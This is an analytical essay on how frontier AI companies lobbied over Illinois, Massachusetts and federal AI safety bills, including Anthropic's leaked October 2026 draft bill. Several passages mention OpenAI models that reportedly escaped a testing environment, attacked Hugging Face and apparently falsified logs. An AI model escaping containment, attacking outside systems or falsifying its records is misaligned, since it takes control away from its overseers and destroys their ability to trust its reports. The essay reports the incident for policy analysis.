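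Both companies testified for the bill, but TechNet's representative criticised it, saying auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. This is a fair objection, since the auditor has to decide whether a company has "substantially complied" with a document the company may have written vaguely. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of AI startups, objected that audits would take money small firms needed. That problem is mostly hypothetical as long as the threshold is $500 million in revenue.

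Kudon also complained that the audits broke a principle of the campaign for state laws, which was that the first three states would all follow the same framework. OpenAI endorsed the audits, although it has often asked for consistency and might have been expected to make the same argument.

### Whether the agreement counts against rivalry

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted a law that left out provisions they had supported. The law omits the liability shield OpenAI wanted and does not recognise the European code as a substitute for compliance. It does allow a federal rule as a substitute, but only if that rule requires equivalent audits. The law also omits the child protection plans and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, which Anthropic had supported.

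The loss of the child protection plans matters more for the rivalry explanation. SB 3261 was the closest Illinois came to a bill that would have hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, because OpenAI was the company facing lawsuits over young and vulnerable users of its chatbot. If Anthropic had backed SB 3261 to exploit that weakness, we would expect it to have fought for the child protection clauses or lost interest once they were gone. Instead, it endorsed SB 315 without them. Anthropic may have fought for them in the private talks and lost, but it showed no public sign of caring about them more than the other provisions.

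The agreement is therefore weak evidence against rivalry. SB 315 costs the two companies about the same, and most of the cost doesn't depend on how many customers they have. A company that wanted to hurt its competitor would gain nothing by opposing such a bill and would lose some goodwill. Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would accept the bill if rivalry was driving its lobbying, and an 80 per cent chance otherwise. An observer who started at even odds would then put the chance of rivalry at about 43 per cent.

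The agreement is stronger evidence against the cruder idea that each company opposes whatever the other supports. The companies disagreed about particular clauses and agreed once those clauses were removed. Within two months they disagreed again in Massachusetts, over a new clause.

### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts senators put their AI rules into a $575 million borrowing bill for economic development. The version they released on 16 July was fairly mild. It required large developers to have safety frameworks, let the attorney general sue over violations, and set up a commission to study outside audits and other matters, according to State House News Service's *Poll* (2026).

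A week later, an amendment from Senator Rush made the proposal much stricter. Its text, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), has a yearly compliance audit that copies much of Illinois's. It also requires large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. The evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and could question the company about them. They would review the developer's own risk report, state whether they disagreed with it, and publish their findings with limited redactions. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill just after midnight on 24 July.

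The evaluations must take place at least once every 120 days. Accounts that give a six-month interval probably refer to the developer's own risk report, which it must update at least every 180 days. The developer must also hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. If it published a report only every 180 days, it would need an extra evaluation between each pair of reports to stay within the 120-day limit, or about four evaluations a year. If it published a report every 120 days, three a year would be enough.

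Both the audits and the evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, a year before Illinois's first audits. The amendment does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and the state could not use the findings to halt development, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

Anthropic called the Senate's proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". It had sponsored a poll of 1,264 registered voters. The MassINC Polling Group released the results on 20 July, two days before the Senate was due to start debating the bill. Three-quarters of respondents supported requiring the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties for those that didn't. Two-thirds wanted Massachusetts to take a "leading role" instead of waiting for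 the federal government.

The poll is good evidence that voters liked the mild version of the bill, but much weaker evidence about independent evaluations. MassINC finished interviewing on 1 July, three weeks before the date on Rush's amendment, and the proposals that State House News Service describes have companies checking their own systems. Voters might well have supported independent evaluators too, but most had endorsed proposals without them.

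In an August letter, OpenAI urged Massachusetts lawmakers to consider yearly audits like Illinois's. The company wrote that "fragmented oversight" across the country would be an "unhappy result", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Google also opposed the bill's AI language, while the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project joined Anthropic in supporting it.

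Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, told Ryan that Illinois's audits were like a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. He also warned that the Massachusetts evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the very risks that worried lawmakers.

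Fowler's comparison describes the work involved reasonably well. His warning about delays is less convincing, because the evaluations are scheduled by the calendar rather than around releases. They could still slow a release if they took up the time of the people preparing it, or if a company chose to wait for the results.

The House had passed its version of the borrowing bill, without any AI rules, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July. A conference committee of three senators and three representatives has been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. The deadline would once have been 31 July, but new rules let legislators vote on such bills later in the year (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*).

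The six negotiators working on the Massachusetts bill had still not agreed by early December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The bill fails if the two chambers haven't passed a common text by the end of the session on 5 January 2027. Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, is one of the negotiators. But Governor Maura Healey left AI safeguards out of her original proposal and has been trying to attract AI companies to the state, so a compromise could easily drop the evaluation requirement.

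### Raising the bar or matching it

The companies' disagreement in Massachusetts is partly about what states should do in general. Anthropic wants each state to go further than the last. Fernandez told Politico, as quoted by Tokmakov, "Transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore." By saying "anymore," Fernandez acknowledged a change, since Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in 2025 after legislators removed audits from the bill.

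This approach can work even if only one state adopts it. Developers sell much the same models everywhere, so if Massachusetts made evaluators publish their findings, people in other states could read them too. Those states could also see whether the evaluations were useful before adopting the same requirement.

OpenAI prefers reverse federalism, in which states pass matching laws. Lehane (2026) states the idea most fully in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wants state laws to share three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. "Step by step, they can create a de facto national standard," he writes. He argues that going beyond these elements risks "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that regulators would struggle to enforce.

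Lehane's best argument is that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with "access to classified systems". Judging whether a model could help build a biological or nuclear weapon may require classified information, and a private evaluator hired under Massachusetts law might not have the clearance to see it. Lehane also expects Congress to adopt rules more easily if several large states already share them.

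The patchwork argument is weaker here. Differing laws are a serious problem when complying with one means breaking another, or when each requires a different version of the same work. Massachusetts's yearly audit is so similar to Illinois's that a single audit might largely satisfy both. The evaluations would add a cost, probably a significant one, but they would not conflict with anything Illinois requires.

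OpenAI's preferred standard exists only because Illinois refused to match other states. If Illinois had copied California and New York, Lehane's list would have had no audits. A rule that states should match would have prevented the improvement he now wants them to adopt. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab raised a related worry about SB 315 when he told Capitol News Illinois that modest standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm".

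Anthropic's approach also carries a risk, because if every state has to outdo the last, legislators may add duties faster than anyone can find out whether the earlier ones work. Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028, so Massachusetts would be going beyond an untested system. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Whether that favours OpenAI depends on whether the evaluations count as transparency or as detailed rules, since they would mostly produce more published information.

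### Why the companies split again

OpenAI clearly likes uniform laws, but that preference does not seem to determine its position. In August it urged Massachusetts to match Illinois but asked California to add duties that Illinois had not adopted, on monitoring models during training. In May it had accepted Illinois's departure from the other two states. According to Tokmakov's summary of Politico's reporting, it had earlier pressed Governor Hochul to align New York's law with California's.

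A better predictor of OpenAI's position is how much control it would keep. Under its California proposal, OpenAI would do the monitoring itself. Illinois's auditors will compare its conduct with a framework that it wrote. In Massachusetts, outsiders would decide how dangerous its models were and could publicly contradict the company three or four times a year. OpenAI accepts outside testing in principle, since Lehane wants the federal government to lead it. But in August 2026 no federal law required such testing, so a Massachusetts law matching Illinois's would have left OpenAI with no binding duty to undergo it.

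Rivalry may be a motive for the lobbying in Massachusetts, and the best argument for this rests on the evaluators' published reports. If the same evaluators assessed every large developer, customers and journalists could compare the companies, and one that expected to do well, as Anthropic might, would gain at the others' expense. Google's opposition would also fit this explanation. But a company might also expect to do well because it had taken the risks seriously, so the evidence doesn't show whether it is lobbying out of rivalry or sincere concern about safety.

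The details of the proposal are some evidence against rivalry as the motive. The risk reports would have to cover models that a company uses internally if they are much more capable than anything it has released. In the spring, Anthropic had said its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public. A requirement to let outsiders examine such models and publish their findings would have exposed Anthropic at least as much as OpenAI. No clause singles out consumer chatbots, advertising or any other part of the business where OpenAI or Google is larger.

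The business-model explanation doesn't fit this split well. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to closed models and would pay roughly the same for evaluators, yet they took opposite sides. The explanation could still be right if one of them releases models much more often or already pays for similar evaluations, because their added costs would then differ. Anthropic's support would be less significant if it was already doing most of what the amendment requires, as it was with SB 53.

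Belief in the rules explains Anthropic's position better in Massachusetts than it did in California. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when the bill was close to passing and had lost most of its demanding parts. It backed the Massachusetts rules when the House had left them out, the governor had not asked for them and two large competitors opposed them. It also put resources into the campaign. A photograph in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) shows Anthropic's logo behind the speakers at an Axios event in the autumn, where Finegold made the case for state action. But these resources were small for a company that, according to Transformer, was reportedly about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. Anthropic's reputation as the safety-minded developer is also worth money, and a poll and an event are cheap ways to maintain it.

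## Federal override of state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Congress can override the California, New York and Illinois laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ban that would have stopped states from enforcing any of them for ten years. Republicans had put the ban into President Trump's tax bill, which the Senate could pass without Democratic votes. The ban included no federal safety rule to replace the state laws.

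### The ten-year ban

The ban was a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Most companies left the lobbying to trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce. Microsoft lobbied more openly. Fred Humphries, who runs its US government affairs, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

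Meta's support for the ban fits its business model, which had already given it reason to oppose SB 1047. But the ban would have freed every developer from state rules, so Meta's support isn't evidence that it wanted to hurt a competitor.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban on state AI laws in a newspaper op-ed in June 2025. He wrote that he sympathised with worries about inconsistent state laws and China, but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", as quoted in *In 10 years, all bets are off*. He proposed a federal law that would make frontier developers publish how they test their models, and was willing to let it replace state laws. So he objected to giving up state laws without a federal law in return, rather than defending states' right to legislate as a principle.

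The op-ed is fairly good evidence that Amodei believed what he wrote. The ban would have saved Anthropic the same costs as everyone else, and nobody yet knew whether it would pass. Senior White House officials wanted it, so Amodei was annoying an administration whose goodwill would have helped his company. On the other hand, an op-ed takes little effort, and this one suited a company that markets itself as the careful developer.

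At least four Republican senators had reservations about the ban, and the party could lose only three votes and still pass it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The opposition was smaller than that margin implies, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost.

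Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, but failed. Trump then issued an executive order in December, and the White House released recommendations in March 2026. In June 2026 Trump was still urging Congress to override state AI rules, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

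A few months before the Senate vote, the companies had told the White House what they wanted in comments on its AI Action Plan. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state legislation. It counted 781 AI-related state bills that year and argued that burdensome state laws would benefit China, whose developers would not have to comply with them.

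Google asked for federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state rules on frontier models. It complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks and too little to how regulation could hurt the country's competitiveness. Meta also wanted Washington to override state laws. It warned that if American companies stopped giving away open models, developers elsewhere would build on Chinese ones.

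In its submission, Anthropic cited China to argue for tighter controls on chip exports and for the government to keep its ability to test models for national security risks, but did not ask for relief from state law.

The China argument is a better reason for light rules than for national ones. If mandatory testing slows American developers, it does so whether California or the federal government requires it. State lawmaking adds only the burden of meeting several sets of rules at once, and in March 2025 no state had yet passed a frontier safety law. The companies were asking for protection from a patchwork of state laws that they expected, and OpenAI's proposed remedy would also have left it with no binding safety rules.

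### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the ten-year ban, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would override some state laws for three years and replace them with federal audits and disclosure rules. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

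Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had harshly criticized Illinois's SB 3444, thought the draft was the best federal proposal yet but that Congress should not pass it as written (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). It would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, $100 million a year and the power to regulate. CAISI would have licensed auditors to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors only check whether a company has followed its own framework.

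Bullock argues for federal rules mainly because a federal agency could write the detailed requirements. Under the Illinois law, a developer picks and pays its auditor, and no agency has explicit authority to set standards for the work, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could make rules on conflicts of interest, revoke the licence of an auditor who approved everything, and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a brief, general framework, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

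That example is about as close as the draft comes to supporting the rivalry explanation. A minimum standard would make xAI do work that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have mostly done already. But writing a better framework is a modest fixed cost for a company of xAI's size, so the requirement would win its competitors few customers, if any.

Bullock objected to the preemption clause, which covered any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". No earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so its scope was uncertain. Bullock thought most safety advocates would have accepted the trade, or at least stopped opposing it, if the clause had covered only the California, New York and Illinois laws. He expected a court to read it more broadly. The draft also had opponents who disliked any preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a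 Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. One of the added sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, issued a statement citing an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, presumably a reference to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

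The bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the state laws, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The duties then grow with the developer's size over the previous three years, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
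- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also retain a federally licensed evaluator, who judges whether its precautions are good enough.

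OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft would almost certainly all be in the top tier, so the tiers don't favour one of them over another. The spending test does cover laboratories with huge training budgets and little revenue, which the state laws don't. Commerce officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the evaluator to apply a cost-benefit test, under which precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. On a simple calculation the expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes if its expected benefits exceed $1 billion. A commercially successful model could easily exceed that, and the developer will usually know more about the benefits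 than the evaluator does.

Fines for breaking the disclosure and evaluation rules can reach $1 million a day for each violation. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, however long the violation lasts.

An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing and challenge a final order in court.

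These orders would also be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has a particular interest in that clause. Bullock recounts that on 12 June 2026 the administration used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials who cited imminent catastrophe would have had to follow the act's procedure, though they could presumably still have used export controls by citing a different reason. Two days before the export order, Anthropic published its own proposal for a federal power to block models, so the order can't have prompted the proposal.

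### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state laws

The new preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. It covers developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws to developers. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue over violations. But the new clause has no end date, while the June draft's preemption would have ended after three years.

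The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether it would block existing laws. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a duty already in force arguably isn't new. But the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. The ban would plainly also cover the independent evaluations that Massachusetts was considering.

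The clause might also leave states free to pass much tougher laws. It covers disclosures, audits and incident reports, so it doesn't seem to apply to a rule that bans the release of dangerous models or requires a kill switch. A court might find that such a rule conflicts with the federal one, but a company that wanted to be rid of all state safety laws would still have good reason to ask for wider language.

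The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by 17 September. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its session ends, will have to be reintroduced.

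### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law at a convenient time, on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before, the Great American AI Act draft was coming out, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders that week.

OpenAI's plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposes much more than the company's 2025 submission did. Developers would publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire auditors every year. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had the staff and equipment. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI also wrote that liability rules should not include "blanket safe harbors", three weeks after withdrawing its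 support for the Illinois bill that contained one.

CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's reason is that a new agency needs time to become competent. That is sensible, but it also means an underfunded agency would not delay any releases. The evaluations' effect would depend on CAISI's funding, which Congress could later cut without restoring the state laws.

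OpenAI also proposed that outside organisations certified by CAISI periodically assess how far developers have got in using AI to automate AI research. Two months later it opposed a similar requirement in Massachusetts. The two differ partly in who is in charge and partly in who reads the results. OpenAI's assessors would send their findings to CAISI, while the Massachusetts evaluators would publish theirs.

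In September OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports "parts" of the bill, though press accounts tend to call this an endorsement of the bill itself. CBS News also describes this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside review. The June plan had already asked for yearly audits, but this was the first time OpenAI had backed such a mandate in an actual bill. In July Lehane had been similarly careful about the Great American AI Act draft, calling it "a productive step forward" with many provisions "worthy of support".

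Partial support carries little risk for a company and leaves it free to change its position. OpenAI can take credit for the audits while arguing in private about the emergency orders, which go beyond anything it asked for in June.

### Anthropic's framework

In its proposal, published on 10 June, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should not preempt state law without a "rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Even then, it wrote, preemption should cover only the functions that the federal law takes over, and complying with that law should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

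The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, and that either earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion a year on research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue.

Anthropic's clearest difference from OpenAI is that it also wants the government to be able to "block or deter" the release of dangerous models. It is less firm about how, and its framework offers several options. In the mildest, an agency would have to go to court and could act only on certain violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the stronger power to act on the Secretary's own finding.

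Anthropic's condition for preemption is hard to pin down because it requires a federal law to match the framework's strongest measures, and the framework lists several ways to enforce them. Anthropic can therefore decide later whether a given bill is good enough. That helps it in a negotiation, but it also makes the condition weaker evidence of what the company would accept than it first appears.

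Anthropic's condition for accepting a federal override has become stricter since 2025, when Amodei would have given up state laws in return for a federal disclosure rule. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that AI is advancing so fast that transparency alone is no longer enough, and cites the thousands of serious software flaws that the company's Mythos model had found. This belief could explain the stricter condition. The transparency laws that three states have passed could also explain it, since a federal law that only required transparency would now add little to them.

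The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act ended up close to Anthropic's position on how broadly the bill should preempt state law. Their summary describes preemption as matched to "the governance functions the Act occupies", close to the wording Anthropic had used six weeks earlier. Bullock and others had also asked for a narrower clause, so the result may not be due to Anthropic. The bill is still weaker than Anthropic's framework in other ways, including its higher computing threshold and fines that don't grow with revenue.

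Anthropic's framework is stricter than the House bill, the FRONTIER Act, on some points but less strict on loss of control. It would require a developer to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, while the House bill has no such condition. The attack on Hugging Face would arguably have been reportable under the House bill. It probably would not have been under Anthropic's framework, unless the falsified logs had brought it under the separate category for deception. OpenAI's June plan probably would not have covered the attack either, because it applied to incidents "involving deployed models" and these models were still in testing. Both companies wrote their proposals before the attack became public.

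### One national rule, and how strict

The dispute over preemption involves two questions, whether one national rule should replace the state laws and how demanding that rule should be. The companies divide differently on each, and some of their answers have changed. News stories often combine the two questions and describe a fight over preemption, with OpenAI for it and Anthropic against it.

| Company | Should one national rule replace state laws? | What should the national rule require? |
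| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Yes | Voluntary cooperation |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Yes, once a full federal law exists | Yearly audits and federal testing, with no power to block |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Only in exchange for a federal disclosure law | Publication of testing and safety measures |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as its framework, and only for the same functions | Independent evaluators and some power to block or deter releases |
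| Google, March 2025 | Yes, for frontier models | Light rules that take account of competitiveness |
| Meta, 2025 | Yes; the ten-year ban was a top priority | The ban required nothing |
| Microsoft, June 2025 | Yes, judging by Humphries's warning | The ban required nothing |

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted that a federal law could replace state laws, but each attached a condition, and OpenAI's is easier to meet. They therefore disagree mostly about how strict the federal law should be. They also disagree about what states should do in the meantime, with OpenAI wanting matching laws and Anthropic wanting stronger ones. The main division over preemption itself is between these two companies and those that were willing in 2025 to remove state laws without a federal rule to replace them, a group that included OpenAI in March 2025.

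Support for the ten-year ban is poor evidence of how Meta or Microsoft would respond to a strict national rule, because almost any company would prefer no rules to fifty sets of them. TechNet, which lobbies for Google, Meta, Microsoft and many others, was friendly but vague about the 2026 bills. It called the June draft "a constructive starting point" and welcomed the FRONTIER Act without endorsing it. OpenAI and Anthropic are also members, and the association may have been unable to agree on a firmer position.

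Meta's business model gives it a reason to be wary of the FRONTIER Act that sellers of closed models don't have. The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new catastrophic-risk assessment. An emergency order on a model would also normally cover modified versions of it, including copies Meta can't recall.

A strict national bill would show whether a company wants uniform rules or light ones. Senate negotiators were discussing a bill similar to this in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would override state laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block some models, subject to challenge in court. These terms look closer to Anthropic's position than to OpenAI's, but Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie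 lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks and Anthropic was sceptical.

One explanation is that OpenAI cares more about having a single rule than about how strict it is, and was ready to accept a blocking power that it had argued against in June. That would be some evidence that its objection to a patchwork of state laws was sincere. Another is that both companies expected the blocking power to be weak, as it would be if developers decided which models were unsafe. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests, and the sceptics, including Democrats and safety groups, feared that the industry would end up policing itself.

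The second explanation seems more likely because it accounts for both companies' behaviour, not only OpenAI's. It also fits their disagreement in Massachusetts. Rivalry adds little to this explanation, since the draft would have applied to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

The Senate's rival plans also differed on who would run the tests. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard that dealt with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, was not part of the negotiations. On 7 October she published principles under which the government and outside groups would continuously test models against federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). That same month, a draft of Anthropic's own federal bill leaked, which set out the company's preferences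 in legal language.

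## Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill, October 2026

Anthropic meant only a few congressional offices to see its draft bill, so the leak allows a rare comparison between what a frontier developer asks for in private and what it says in public. The draft is also more specific evidence than an endorsement, because Anthropic could choose every clause. A company that backs a legislator's bill may have to accept clauses it would not have written, as OpenAI said it had done in Illinois.

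Politico first reported on the draft bill on 16 October 2026, citing three anonymous people who knew about the effort, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A spokesperson said the draft represented the framework Anthropic had published in June and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

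The draft runs to 37 pages, carries a "Privileged & Confidential" header and was last edited on 29 September. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, points out that the draft never names Anthropic and is unfinished. The findings section is empty and there are three alternatives for the title. The penalties are in brackets or blank, so nobody can say how much a developer would have paid for breaking the rules.

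### What the draft would have done

The draft would have made the Commerce Department the regulator of frontier AI. Developers would have had to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would have assessed the largest developers and their models every 180 days. The evaluators would have had to register with Commerce but would not have needed a licence. Developers could have paid them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

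An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have had 72 hours to tell Commerce. To stop the model, Commerce would have had to ask a federal court in Washington, which could have suspended it for an initial 45 days. The court could have acted only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

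| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Outside evaluators | Review a risk report at least every six months | Federally licensed; only for very large developers | Register themselves; assess models every 180 days |
| Who can block a model | Several options; in the mildest, a court | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to challenge in court | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
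| Grounds for blocking | In the mildest option, violations such as a missing evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk above the $1 billion or 50-person threshold, from three named causes |
| State laws overridden | Only those whose functions a very strong federal law takes over | Disclosure, audits and evaluations, incident reports | The same, plus state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

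The draft follows Anthropic's public framework on the computing threshold, the frequency of evaluations and the right to sue developers under state law, but it is weaker on blocking. The draft uses the mildest of the framework's several options and apparently narrows it further, since a missing evaluation would no longer be enough to go to court.

The draft departs most from the framework on preemption. The framework made preemption conditional on a federal law as strong as the strongest measures it listed, but the draft allows it with a law only as strong as one of the weakest.

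The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some other respects. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credits it with good rules on developers' security and ways of handling both models that escape containment and the risks of AI automating AI research. The framework had required developers to report losing control of a model only if someone was hurt, so Anthropic may have learned from the attack on Hugging Face. The draft also appears to have required evaluators for more companies, because its revenue threshold was $500 million, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's for the same duty.

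### The critics and Anthropic's first reply

Hashim still judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement at length and argues with it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

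Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill. The draft put those ideas into legal language but left out some of what Anthropic hoped would eventually become law. Some ideas, such as Amodei's proposals for slowing development, were too new to draft as legislation. Mowshowitz accepted that a draft bill is not a wish list, but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic would still offer this one as a starting point in September. Negotiations usually change a company's opening text, and in Congress they were more likely to weaken it than strengthen it.

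Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He had made the same complaint about Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed, so Anthropic's draft was no looser on this point than what the company had already publicly accepted. But Illinois can fix its law next year, whereas under Anthropic's draft Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model, and the states would have lost their power to do so.

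This rigidity is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's leaders say about the pace of AI. In a June essay on AI policy, Amodei worried that policymakers' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. According to Hashim, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be fully able to improve itself next year. Anyone who expects progress that fast should want a regulator that can change its rules without waiting for Congress.

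**Blocking a model.** The draft told the court to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, was "viscerally angry" about the bill and objected that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A sensible judge would consider that harm anyway, since preventing it is the reason for the request. The rule against deference seems more serious. Few judges know much about frontier models, and this one would have had to decide quickly whether a disaster was imminent, while giving no special weight to the views of the people who had examined the model.

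Cimino defended the court's role as a safeguard against abuse and compared it to emergency powers over workplace hazards and dangerous chemicals. But he conceded that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards and chemicals are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He noted that even under the workplace law, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also pointed out that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be the evaluator, whom the developer chooses.

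Calvin also claims that the draft would make it harder for a court to restrict a model than it is under existing law, which is plausible but uncertain. The draft would have created a federal way to seek a court order and eliminated the state ones. Whether that would have made restrictions harder to obtain overall depends on how willing state courts would have been to order them.

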